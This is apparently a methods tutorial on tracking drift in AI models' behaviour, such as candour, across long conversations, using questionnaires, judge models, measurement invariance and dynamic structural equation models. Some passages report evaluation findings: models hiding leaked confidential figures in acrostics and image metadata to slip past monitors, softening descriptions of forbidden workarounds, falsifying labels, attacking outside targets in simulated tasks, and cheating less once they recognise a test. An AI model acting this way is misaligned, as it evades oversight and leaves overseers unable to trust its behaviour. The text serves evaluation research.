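Comparisons between models can still be useful despite Molenaar's argument. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* proposes formalizing a theory of the process and deriving from it what should appear at each level. For instance, if reply length explains the negative correlation within conversations, that correlation should weaken when the assistant has no length limit.

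### What questionnaires measure

Questionnaires are a tempting source of indicators, because they are cheap and come with human norms. They also have a well-known weakness. Someone who tends to agree with everything will agree both with "I worry about things" and with "I keep my cool". Psychologists therefore include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer x as

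x = m + k(T − m) + b + e

where m is the midpoint of the scale, T the trait, b the response bias and e noise. The key, k, is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. A respondent's forward answers then average T + b and their reversed answers 2m − T + b. Half the difference between the two averages, plus m, estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus m, estimates the bias.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model might average 4.5 on the forward items for neuroticism and 3.9 on the reversed ones. Its trait estimate would then be 3.3 and its bias 1.2. A test with only forward items would put its neuroticism at 4.5, and a test with only reversed items would put it at 2.1.

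Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 personality and risk instruments, including a 300-item inventory that 20,993 people had also taken. Excluding item-level noise, response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance between models on that inventory, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

The bias also made poor tests look reliable. Cronbach's α, the usual measure of how well a test's items agree, reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but agreement fell to about zero on balanced ones. The same happened with behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a model may prefer whichever option is labelled "B".

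More capable models showed less bias. On a common scale, the mean bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The newest OpenAI models in the panel were from the GPT-5.4 family, so current models could be less biased.

A share of 81 to 90% can mean that the bias is large or that the models hardly differ in the trait. Both seem to be true here, since the trait estimates cluster near the midpoint. The result also concerns differences between models. A bias that stays the same throughout a conversation cancels out when the researcher compares turn 40 with turn 1. But a bias that grows during the conversation would look just like drift on a test with only forward items.

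Models differ in ways that response bias can't explain. For *Machine individuality* (2026), Kriegmair and Wulff had 10 open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and morality, five times each. They split the variance into agreement about the word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reaction to each word, and noise. Repeating the ratings let them separate particular reactions from noise. Particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A model's reactions on one scale were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other scales than from other models' reactions. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether any of this predicts behaviour outside the rating task.

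Different questionnaires share more than response bias. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component captured 47.1% of the variance between models in these scores. The share would presumably be lower for individual answers, because the summary scores leave out much of their variety.

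Models at one end of this component agreed more with statements about feelings and inner life, and less with statements that make a good impression. A general tendency to agree can't alone explain the component, because items about emotional overwhelm and items about loneliness relate to it in opposite directions. The interpretation is still partial, since six human-rated properties of the items explained 22.1% of the variance in how items related to the component.

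A component this broad is a hazard for tracking. The ContextEcho experiments found that many models state preferences more freely after a long work session. If they also become more likely to claim feelings, their scores on dozens of questionnaires could shift together, and a researcher might mistake a single change of character for several.

When questions are asked in sequence, their order can also affect the answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models the 71 items of two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders, with earlier questions and answers still in the context. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Items the researchers rewrote to suit language models were about as unstable as the originals.

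Tosato and colleagues ran this test with random sampling off, and the order of the items affected the answers only when earlier items stayed in the context. The variation is therefore a response to context, although they conclude that current models may lack the basis for consistent behaviour. A dynamic model should try to explain this variation, and asking each item in its own fork of the conversation would remove it. In a separate test with paraphrased items, keeping the history made answers more variable in 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in four larger ones. A fall in variability over a conversation could therefore come from how the items are asked.

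### Self-reports and behaviour

A model's answers to even a balanced, consistent questionnaire may be only weakly related to its behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The direct statements yielded five factors (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity), all with an α of at least 0.93.

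Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three language-model judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across models, human ratings correlated on average at 0.51 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.09 with self-reports (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Even with the noise in the human ratings, correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor.

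Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with 25 models even its interval includes zero. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait with the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

In the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the self-ratings of simulated students with ADHD rose slightly while the judges' ratings fell. This suggests that a model can misreport changes in its behaviour as well as its usual level. Self-reports are therefore best left out of the factor for candour. A researcher can still collect them on forks, as a separate series, to see whether a model's description of itself changes along with its behaviour.

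Behaviour is closer to what the developer cares about, but it depends on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make over 1.2 million choices between two options, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities mostly held, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In the dynamic model, the writing task is part of the input. Even a precisely measured candour score from business plans may therefore be a poor guide to candour in medical advice.

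Language-model judges also make errors. In Contreras's data, the models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The evidence for this difference is a single test with a p-value of 0.04, but it is a reason not to validate a questionnaire with language-model judges alone. The judges' ratings of verbosity also correlated much more strongly with word count than people's ratings did (0.87 against 0.44). If an assistant's replies get longer over a conversation, the judges' ratings could show a change that human readers would hardly notice.

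For an activation measure, the researcher finds a direction in the network's activations that separates, say, flattering replies from frank ones, and then computes how far the activations at each turn point that way. Tosato and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that such "persona vectors" can be used to monitor personality shifts during deployment. The score needs no judge, but the meaning of a direction can change during a conversation, so the score is useful alongside other indicators but risky to rely on alone.

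### Building the measure

Mixed keying works for behaviour as well as questionnaires. In the sampling plan, all four business plans had a serious flaw, so an assistant that had only become harsher would score as more candid. The developer could replace two with sound plans and have the judges rate how negative each verdict is from 0 to 100.

Suppose the flawed plans average 70 and the sound ones 30 at turn 1, then 50 and 10 at turn 40. Half the difference is 20 both times, so the verdicts still depend on the quality of the plan as much as before. Half the sum has fallen from 50 to 30, so the assistant has become gentler about everything. If the developer had tested only flawed plans, they would have mistaken the 20-point fall for a loss of candour. General gentleness may matter too, since it could be flattery, but it needs its own latent variable.

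The indicators should come from different methods so that they don't share the same errors. For candour, two judge models from different developers could rate the replies, a program could check whether each reply mentions the planted flaw, and a projection of the model's activations could be the fourth indicator if its weights are open. People should rate a sample of early and late replies to check that the judges' ratings change in the same way as their own.

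The developer then needs two reliability figures, because a measure can be excellent for comparing models and poor for tracking one. For a single indicator, Nacke and Mayer's within-person reliability becomes

λ_W² Var(η) / (λ_W² Var(η) + Var(ε))

Within-trajectory reliability is the share of the variation within trajectories that reflects real changes in the state. Differences in usual level between trajectories don't affect it. In *Assessing affect in adolescents with e-diaries*, the reliability of a tension scale was 0.88 between people and 0.41 within them, compared with 0.91 and 0.72 for negative affect.

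The gap can be wider for language models, whose usual levels may differ a lot. Suppose models' usual levels have a variance of 400, the state has a variance of 16 within a trajectory, and a single score has an error variance of 64. With λ_W at 1, an average over 40 turns has a reliability above 0.99 for ranking models, but a single score has a reliability of only 16/80, or 0.2, for measuring change within a trajectory. If the true inertia were 0.5, consecutive scores within a trajectory would correlate at only 0.1, because measurement error doesn't carry over from one turn to the next.

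Averaging the eight probe replies planned for each point raises the reliability for change to 8 × 16 / (8 × 16 + 64), or 0.67, if their errors are independent. The spread between the two replies on each fork doesn't reveal mistakes that a judge makes about both, so the developer should also compare the two judges' ratings of the same reply.

There is no standard estimate of within-person reliability. *Extending reliability to intensive longitudinal data with the Kalman filter* calls the existing methods a "patchwork", and *Slider versus Likert scales* follows earlier advice to compute several estimates and compare them. One of the two methods in the latter paper uses DSEM and lets loadings, error variances and inertia differ from person to person, which would also suit trajectories from different AI models.

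## Testing whether the measure keeps its meaning over time

A score can be reliable at every turn but mean something different at turn 40 than at turn 1. Psychologists know this problem from treatment studies. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites a 2016 study by Fried and colleagues in which the factor structure of several widely used depression scales changed between assessments. When a patient's total score on such a scale falls, the patient may be less depressed or may have come to interpret the questions differently.

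Measurement invariance is the condition that the same latent state gives the same expected scores at every time and in every group compared. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a stricter definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | η, g) = F(X | η)

F is the distribution of the scores X, η is the latent state, and g is the group or, in a study of drift, the part of the conversation. If the condition holds, knowing whether a turn came early or late doesn't help predict its scores once we know how candid the assistant is at that turn.

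### Four levels of invariance

In the factor model, invariance can fail in the structure, the loadings, the intercepts or the error variances. In *How to explore within-person and between-person measurement model differences*, Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and De Roover (2022) distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must stay the same | What a developer can compare between early and late turns |
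|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and which indicators load on each | Whether the same indicators still belong together |
| Weak (metric) | Also the loadings | How much candour varies and how strongly it reacts to events |
| Strong | Also the intercepts | The average level of candour, and therefore drift |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread and turn-to-turn correlation of the raw scores |

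A study of drift needs the strong level. Unequal error variances don't bias the average, but they distort raw correlations. Suppose candour has a variance of 64 on the judge's scale and an inertia of 0.5. If the judge finds late replies harder to rate and the error variance rises from 36 to 192, the correlation between consecutive scores drops from 0.32 to about 0.13, although the inertia of candour hasn't changed. A model that estimates the error variance separately for early and late turns avoids mistaking this drop for a change in inertia.

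### Turns, contexts and versions

A measure that works the same way at turns 1 and 40 of a conversation about tax may work differently in a code review. Code reviewers are expected to list faults, so even an evasive assistant may list some, and the number of faults would then be a poor measure of its candour. Vogelsmeier and colleagues give a human example. Some adolescents distinguish finely between emotions, and their answers reflect perhaps four factors. Just before an exam, the same adolescents may attend only to whether they feel good or bad, and their answers then reflect a single factor.

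The test itself may also change between model versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards. Developers can keep the old replies and have the current judge rate them again, which psychologists usually cannot do. This removes differences caused by changes in the judge, but the new version's style may still affect the judge's ratings.

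Versions can behave differently and still meet invariance. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* separates the parameters that link a state to its scores from those that describe how the state changes. Two versions can share every loading and intercept but differ in their usual level, μ, or their inertia, φ, which are the differences a developer wants to find.

### A shifted intercept that looks like drift

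Suppose three judge models rate an assistant's candour, each with a loading of 1. The assistant is exactly as candid at turn 40 as at turn 1, but its replies have become longer, and the third judge gives long replies lower ratings.

| Indicator | Turn 1 | Turn 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Second judge | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Third judge | 77 | 62 | −15 |
| Average | 77 | 72 | −5 |

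Suppose two judges' ratings stay the same while a third judge's ratings fall by 15 points. The average falls by five, which looks like drift to a developer who tracks only the average. A real five-point fall would have lowered all three ratings by five. A factor model with fixed intercepts can't reproduce the observed changes, and its poor fit suggests that the third judge's scoring has changed.

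The developer could easily detect this with the 40-conversation sampling plan. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 12, and the developer averages eight probe replies at each of the two turns, the difference between the third judge's change and the other two judges' average change has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The developer would probably detect even a four-point shift.

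With the third judge alone, the developer would have one equation, −15 = Δν + Δη, and two unknowns. The intercept could have fallen by 15, or candour could have, or each could account for part of the fall. A second judge would reveal a disagreement but not which judge had changed. With three, the developer can go with the majority. The majority would be wrong if candour had really fallen by 15 and the first two judges had both become more lenient by exactly that amount, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

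Some intercept shifts can't be distinguished from a real change in candour. If every intercept falls by 10 times its indicator's loading, indicators with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 fall by 10, 8 and 3 points. A 10-point fall in candour lowers them by the same amounts, so the model fits equally well either way, and collecting more conversations doesn't help. This is most likely when one judge supplies all the indicators, because a worse general impression of late replies can lower all the judge's ratings together.

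### Why measurements shift during a run

Length and style are the best-documented causes. In Contreras's data, the judges' ratings of verbosity followed word count much more closely than people's ratings did. OpenAI's card gives examples of the effect of wording from tests in which one model monitors another, sometimes by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). On a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra often described a forbidden workaround as normal modularisation of the code, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. At short lengths, the monitor was less accurate on Astra. OpenAI attributes this mostly to where the monitor set its threshold and partly to Astra's milder wording.

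In another of these tests, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them in subtler places, such as acrostics and image metadata. A monitor that could see only the models' actions therefore caught Astra more often. A developer who used the monitor's flags as an indicator of honesty would conclude that Astra was less honest than Sol, although both had leaked the same information.

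A probe can also start to seem out of place as the conversation changes. A request to assess a business plan is unremarkable at the start of a chat but strange after six hours of debugging, and the model may react to that strangeness. Evidence on this is indirect. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they worked through a questionnaire. The models apparently inferred from the accumulating items that they were being evaluated, and the effect was larger in more capable models. Forking the conversation for each probe prevents this accumulation, but a probe can still seem out of place.

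Compaction could change what an indicator measures. Suppose one indicator of candour is whether the assistant admits its earlier mistakes. If the compaction summary leaves out a mistake, the assistant can no longer admit it, however candid it is, and the indicator's loading falls towards zero. The ContextEcho experiments found almost no average change in scores across compactions, but this doesn't show that the loadings stayed the same. A change in measurement could also have cancelled out a real change in behaviour.

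When a model refuses some questions, its score covers a different set of questions than before. Suppose a model averages 4.5 on five items and 2.5 on five others, for an overall average of 3.5. If it stops answering three items from the lower group, its average rises to 3.9 even though its other answers stay the same. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. After retries, 13% of items still had no valid answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

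The gaps depended on the subject and language of the items. They affected about a quarter of the extraversion items on a Big Five questionnaire, but under 3.4% of items on subjects such as dominance and moral disengagement. Kimi-K2 left 34% of items unanswered in English and 6% in Chinese. Shao and colleagues therefore analyse the gaps as a second kind of response. A developer measuring drift should at least compare the same items at both times and plot the refusal rate next to the score.

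### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a probe as a test may answer it differently from the same request by a real user. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's card, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the second-highest setting.

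In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, than in GPT-6 Astra (the card's highlights are discussed in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

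A small experiment shows how much recognizing a test could matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The difference between the versions was 23 percentage points without the sentence and 46 with it. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a cruder cue than anything in a normal probe.

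An assistant's recognition of probes can completely hide a drift in its candour. Suppose an assistant scores 95 on every probe it recognises and scores at its true level of candour on the rest. At turn 1 it recognises 10% of probes and its true level is 80, so its average score is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 80 = 81.5. By turn 40 it recognises half of them and its true level has fallen to 71, so the average is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 71 = 83. The score has risen by 1.5 points although candour has fallen by nine. The score's loading on candour has also dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, so the probes are less sensitive to any further change.

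If the model recognises the probes and every indicator comes from them, the judges will agree on the wrong answer. The developer can check for this by also scoring the assistant's ordinary replies, which answer the user's own requests. If the ordinary scores fall by nine points while the probe scores rise, at least one of the two measures has changed its meaning. This check is weaker in simulated conversations, because the model may recognise the simulation too.

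Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates how dangerous it is.

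The developer could record whether the AI's written reasoning mentions being tested and include this as a covariate in the latent variable model. But Apollo counted only recognition that appeared in the written reasoning, and OpenAI warns that such recognition may not remain visible there. A later version could therefore recognise just as many tests but mention fewer of them.

### Humans and language models

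Researchers have studied invariance between people and language models more than invariance within a conversation. Invariance between people and models matters for anyone who wants to use human norms, as Vaid and Whillans did for φ, but a developer who only wants to know whether an assistant has become less candid doesn't need it.

Contreras describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models the BFI-2, a standard Big Five questionnaire. The models showed strong response bias, the items didn't form the five groups found in people, and the human factor model fitted badly even where Cronbach's α looked acceptable. More models and better items have not solved the problem. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families with the best of five candidate inventories. Only 3% of the variance in scores lay between models,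 and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. The human five-factor structure therefore fails at the configural level, which rules out comparing a model's trait levels with human ones.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions, and could identify a model from its pattern of answers and refusals. The two results are compatible, because a small difference can be highly reproducible. A pattern of answers can also identify a model without measuring a personality trait.

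Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop tests for them instead. Test designers choose and calibrate items for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to it. The trait may not apply to a model either, since theories of personality summarise the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. Similar average scores for models and people are no evidence that a test measures the same trait in both. A model that answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale averages 3 on a trait with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, which is within the range of trait averages in one human reference sample (2.89 to 3.66).

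Behavioural evidence supports their position. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They compared the sexism scores with stereotyped wording in reference letters, and the racism scores with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users. The correlations were negative, so models that looked more prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show less prejudice in the tasks.

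However, writing new items is not enough. Even the scales Contreras wrote for language models barely predicted how people rated the models' behaviour. A test made for AI still needs evidence that it is valid and that it is invariant across the turns, contexts and versions its users want to compare.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that it makes little sense to judge a model's ability to simulate personalities by tests of invariance, because even human populations often fail them. That is a reasonable point about simulation, but it doesn't justify comparing average scores when invariance fails. Such comparisons are also unsafe between two human groups that use a scale differently.

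Partial invariance is a better alternative to the strict standard. It allows a few indicators to shift, as long as the others stay the same and the model lets the shifted ones vary. *The validity of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ)* gives an example from children with ADHD symptoms. It examines thresholds, which are the points on the latent scale where a rater moves to the next answer category, and which serve as intercepts. In the parents' data, requiring all 50 thresholds to stay equal between baseline and follow-up lowered a common fit index by 0.020. Letting seven of them change reduced that drop to 0.008.

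Language models can also sometimes meet this weaker standard. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer a Big Five questionnaire as particular people, using data about those people. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected grouping of items with various kinds of input data. Qwen 3.5 Plus mostly did so only after some items were removed, many of them reverse-keyed, and it failed altogether in one condition. But the expected grouping is only the configural level, and the models were imitating people, so the result has little bearing on their own dispositions.

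### Finding the shifts and allowing for them

The developer first needs anchor indicators, whose loadings and intercepts the model holds fixed over time. The result depends on which anchor the developer chooses. In the example with three judges, using the first judge as the anchor gives no change in candour and a 15-point fall in the third judge's intercept. Using the third judge gives a 15-point fall in candour and a 15-point rise in each of the other two judges' intercepts. One anchor is enough to calculate a result, but checking that result requires a second anchor. It is best to choose anchors before seeing the results and for reasons other than fit. For candour, an automated check of whether the reply mentions a planted flaw is a good candidate, because it applies the same rule to the same business plans at every turn.

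The developer can test the judges directly by lengthening some stored replies, without changing what they admit or conceal, and having the judges rate both versions. If the third judge rates the longer versions 15 points lower, length explains the whole fall. The test also detects shifts in proportion to the loadings, because the developer knows that candour hasn't changed. It can't detect changes in the assistant, such as getting better at recognising tests.

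Once the cause is known, the model can let the intercept vary with it:

ν(3,t) = ν(3) + κ(L(t) − L(1))

L(t) is the length of the reply at turn t, in hundreds of words, and κ is the effect of each extra hundred words on the third judge's rating. If replies grow from 200 to 500 words and κ is −5, the intercept falls by 15. The developer shouldn't make the same correction to every indicator without evidence, because an assistant may write more to bury bad news, and part of the correction would then remove a real loss of candour. *Measurement in Intensive Longitudinal Data* shows how to include a measurement model in DSEM and test invariance across time and people. Neither is possible once the researcher has averaged the indicators.

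The developer often doesn't know which intercepts have moved. Approximate invariance lets all of them move a little. In a Bayesian model, each change in an intercept gets a prior centred on zero with a small spread, which makes small shifts plausible and large ones improbable. This works well when there are many small shifts in different directions, which tend to cancel out.

It works badly when one judge's intercept shifts a lot. Suppose the prior on intercept changes has a standard deviation of 2 points, and each judge's average change has independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the average changes are 0, 0 and −15, the model estimates that candour fell by 5 points, give or take 1.3. That estimate is wrong, and its margin of error is too small. The model also estimates intercept changes of +4, +4 and −8, the last of which is four times the prior's standard deviation.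 A change that large is a reason to let the third intercept vary freely and fit the model again, which brings the estimated change in candour back to about zero.

These methods all compare turns that the developer has chosen. Latent Markov factor analysis instead searches for the stretches where the measurement model differs. Vogelsmeier and colleagues describe it as sorting observations into a few groups, each with its own loadings, intercepts and error variances, and even its own number of factors. They call the groups "states", but "measurement regimes" is clearer because "state" could also be taken to mean the level of candour.

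The software first estimates the regimes, ignoring the order of the observations. It then assigns each observation to a regime and calculates how uncertain the assignments are. Finally, it estimates the probability of moving from one regime to another, allowing for that uncertainty. In the tutorial's illustration, the probability of staying in the first regime until the next measurement is 0.66, so a stay in that regime lasts about three measurements on average. The method can handle uneven intervals, such as those between the planned probes. *Latent Markov Latent Trait Analysis for Exploring Measurement Model Changes* extends it to ordered categories, such as a judge's ratings from 0 to 3.

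The original application used data from people with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, who rated 18 feelings every evening for about three months. Most moved between three regimes. Covariates can help explain such moves. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* cites a later study that found two structures of emotion and linked switches between them to neuroticism and the intensity of negative events. For an assistant, the covariates could include reply length, a recent compaction and mentions of testing in the model's reasoning.

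The method needs a lot of data. The tutorial uses 4,776 observations of 18 items, whereas the sampling plan gives 1,600 ordinary replies with perhaps four indicators each. That may be enough to find two clearly different regimes, but an exploratory factor analysis needs at least five indicators to estimate two factors. With only four, the plan couldn't detect that candour had split into, say, frankness about the user's work and frankness about the assistant's own mistakes.

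A switch of regime can also reflect a real change in the trait rather than a change in the measurement. The software sets the average of each factor to zero in every regime, so a real fall in candour appears as lower intercepts. The developer has to check whether the scores fell in proportion to their loadings, as they would after a real fall, or whether only some of them fell. If the measurement did change, letting the affected indicator's intercept vary is usually better than keeping only the turns from one regime, as long as two good anchors remain. Keeping only one regime's turns leaves gaps in the series, and estimating inertia requires consecutive turns.

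## Writing down and fitting the dynamic model

Dynamic structural equation modelling (DSEM) combines two models from the earlier sections: the factor model, which links an assistant's candour at one turn to its scores, and the autoregressive model, which links its candour at one turn to its candour at the next. It also adds a multilevel model, which lets each conversation have its own level and dynamics. Asparouhov and colleagues published the framework in 2018. The equations below simplify its restatement in Sørensen's *Efficient Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Structural Equation Models via State Space Marginalization* (2026). Most published applications still leave out the factor model and use raw or summed scores.

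### From scores to an equation for the state

Each score splits into a part that is typical of the conversation and a part that is particular to the turn:

y(i,t) = μ(i) + y_W(i,t)

The score in conversation i at turn t equals that conversation's usual level, μ(i), plus a deviation. If the usual level is 80 and the assistant scores 71, the deviation is −9. DSEM estimates μ(i) together with the model's other parameters. Subtracting the conversation's observed average instead would treat that average as the exact value of μ(i), which biases the estimate of inertia in short series.

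The full framework allows a third part, shared by all conversations at a given turn. It suits language models because turn 10 follows nine exchanges in every conversation. *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data* points out that this part can capture an average trend without the researcher choosing the trend's shape.

With several indicators, the two-level factor model described earlier takes over:

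y(j,i,t) = ν(j) + λ_B(j)μ(i) + λ_W(j)η(i,t) + ε(j,i,t)

As before, μ(i) is the conversation's usual level and η(i,t) is the deviation from it at turn t. Setting the first judge's intercept to 0 and both of its loadings to 1 puts μ and η on that judge's scale. *Using Dynamic Structural Equation Modeling to Examine Between- and Within-Persons Factor Structure* applies this kind of model to symptom ratings from people in psychotherapy.

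Ordinary replies and probe replies need separate error variances. If an ordinary reply happens to be worded unusually bluntly, it stays in the context and can make later replies blunter, so that bluntness can be part of the state. Chance bluntness in a probe reply counts as measurement error, because the reply is discarded with its fork and can't affect later turns. Probe scores may therefore look noisier than ordinary ones even when the same judge rates both.

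The state then follows its own past and the current input:

η(i,t) = φ(i)η(i,t−1) + β(i)x(i,t) + ζ(i,t)

The current deviation equals φ times the previous deviation, plus β times the input x, plus an innovation ζ with mean zero and variance ψ(i). Suppose x is the hostility of the user's message on a scale from 0 to 10, φ is 0.5 and β is −4. If candour was previously 10 points below its usual level, the message has a hostility of 3 and the innovation is +2, the new deviation is −5 − 12 + 2 = −15.

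An input's effect persists because it enters through the state. A message with a hostility of 3 lowers candour by 12 points at once and by 6 points one turn later. If every message has that hostility, candour settles 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24 points below μ. Hostility needs the same zero point in every conversation, such as a neutral message, because if the developer measured it from each conversation's own average, μ(i) would absorb the effect of a consistently hostile user.

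Some inputs may have no lasting effect. For example, a question about the user's novel might lower candour by nine points, but only while the topic lasts. *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Ghojogh, Sepanj and Ghojogh, 2026) gives a general form in which the input can enter the output equation directly, as well as the state equation, and DSEM also allows this. In the paper's state equation, the input at one step changes the state at the next. A user's message comes before the reply in the same turn, so the two must have the same turn number.

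### Letting conversations differ

Four quantities can vary between conversations: the level, the inertia, the reactivity and the size of the innovations. Suppose the developer has changed the system prompt and sets W(i) to 1 for conversations under the new prompt and 0 under the old one. Then:

μ(i) = γ_μ + δ_μW(i) + u_μ(i)

arctanh φ(i) = γ_φ + δ_φW(i) + u_φ(i)

β(i) = γ_β + δ_βW(i) + u_β(i)

ln ψ(i) = γ_ψ + δ_ψW(i) + u_ψ(i)

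In each line, γ is the average under the old prompt, δ is the difference the new prompt makes, and u is the conversation's remaining deviation. The four u terms have a joint normal distribution, so the model also estimates whether, for example, conversations with a low level tend to have high inertia. Without W, 14 numbers describe the population: four averages, four variances and six covariances.

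The transformations keep the estimates within their permitted ranges. The logarithm keeps every variance positive. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, arctanh, maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the whole number line, so no conversation can have an inertia of 1 or more. As a result, the same δ has different effects at different starting points. A δ_φ of 0.3 raises an inertia of 0.5 to 0.69, but it raises an inertia of 0.8 only to 0.89.

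Researchers often assume that the innovation variance is the same for everyone. *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data* notes that it may differ because some people react more strongly to unmeasured influences or encounter more of them. For an assistant, a high ψ(i) could mean that the model varies a lot from one sample to the next or that the user kept changing the subject in ways that x doesn't record.

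W can also stand for the task or the model under test. If it stands for the model, each model should run under every system prompt, because the effects of model and prompt can't be separated if each model has its own prompt. Comparing two or three models takes one W variable for each model after the first. A study of 23 models, like ContextEcho, could instead add a third level, with conversations grouped by model. The random effects can also be used to predict an outcome such as task failure, for example to test whether agents whose errors persist longer are more likely to fail.

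### The state-space form

For a single conversation with one score per turn, the model consists of two equations:

η(t) = φη(t−1) + βx(t) + ζ(t), where ζ has variance Q

y(t) = μ + η(t) + ε(t), where ε has variance R

This is a state-space model, with one equation for how the hidden state changes and another for how it produces the score. Sørensen proves that the within-person part of any DSEM can take this form. If the state depends on the last two turns, the researcher redefines it as a pair:

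(η(t), η(t−1)) = (φ₁η(t−1) + φ₂η(t−2) + ζ(t), η(t−1))

The new pair depends only on the previous pair, (η(t−1), η(t−2)). Longer memories need longer lists but no new theory.

The Kalman filter estimates the hidden state one turn at a time. It starts with a prediction that has variance P and then corrects it with the new score. The gain is the share of the difference between score and prediction that goes into the correction:

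gain = P / (P + R)

The gain is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and the score is precise, and close to 0 when the score is noisy. The correction reduces the variance from P to (1 − gain)P. To predict the next turn, the filter multiplies the estimate by φ and the corrected variance by φ², then adds Q to the variance.

Suppose φ = 0.6, Q = R = 1, there is no input, and scores are measured relative to the usual level. Before any scores arrive, the best prediction of the state is 0, with variance Q/(1 − φ²) ≈ 1.56, the state's long-run variance. The first score is 2 and the second is 0.

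| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | 0 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the prediction | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Score | 2 | 0 |
| Gain | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Corrected estimate | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.61 | 0.55 |

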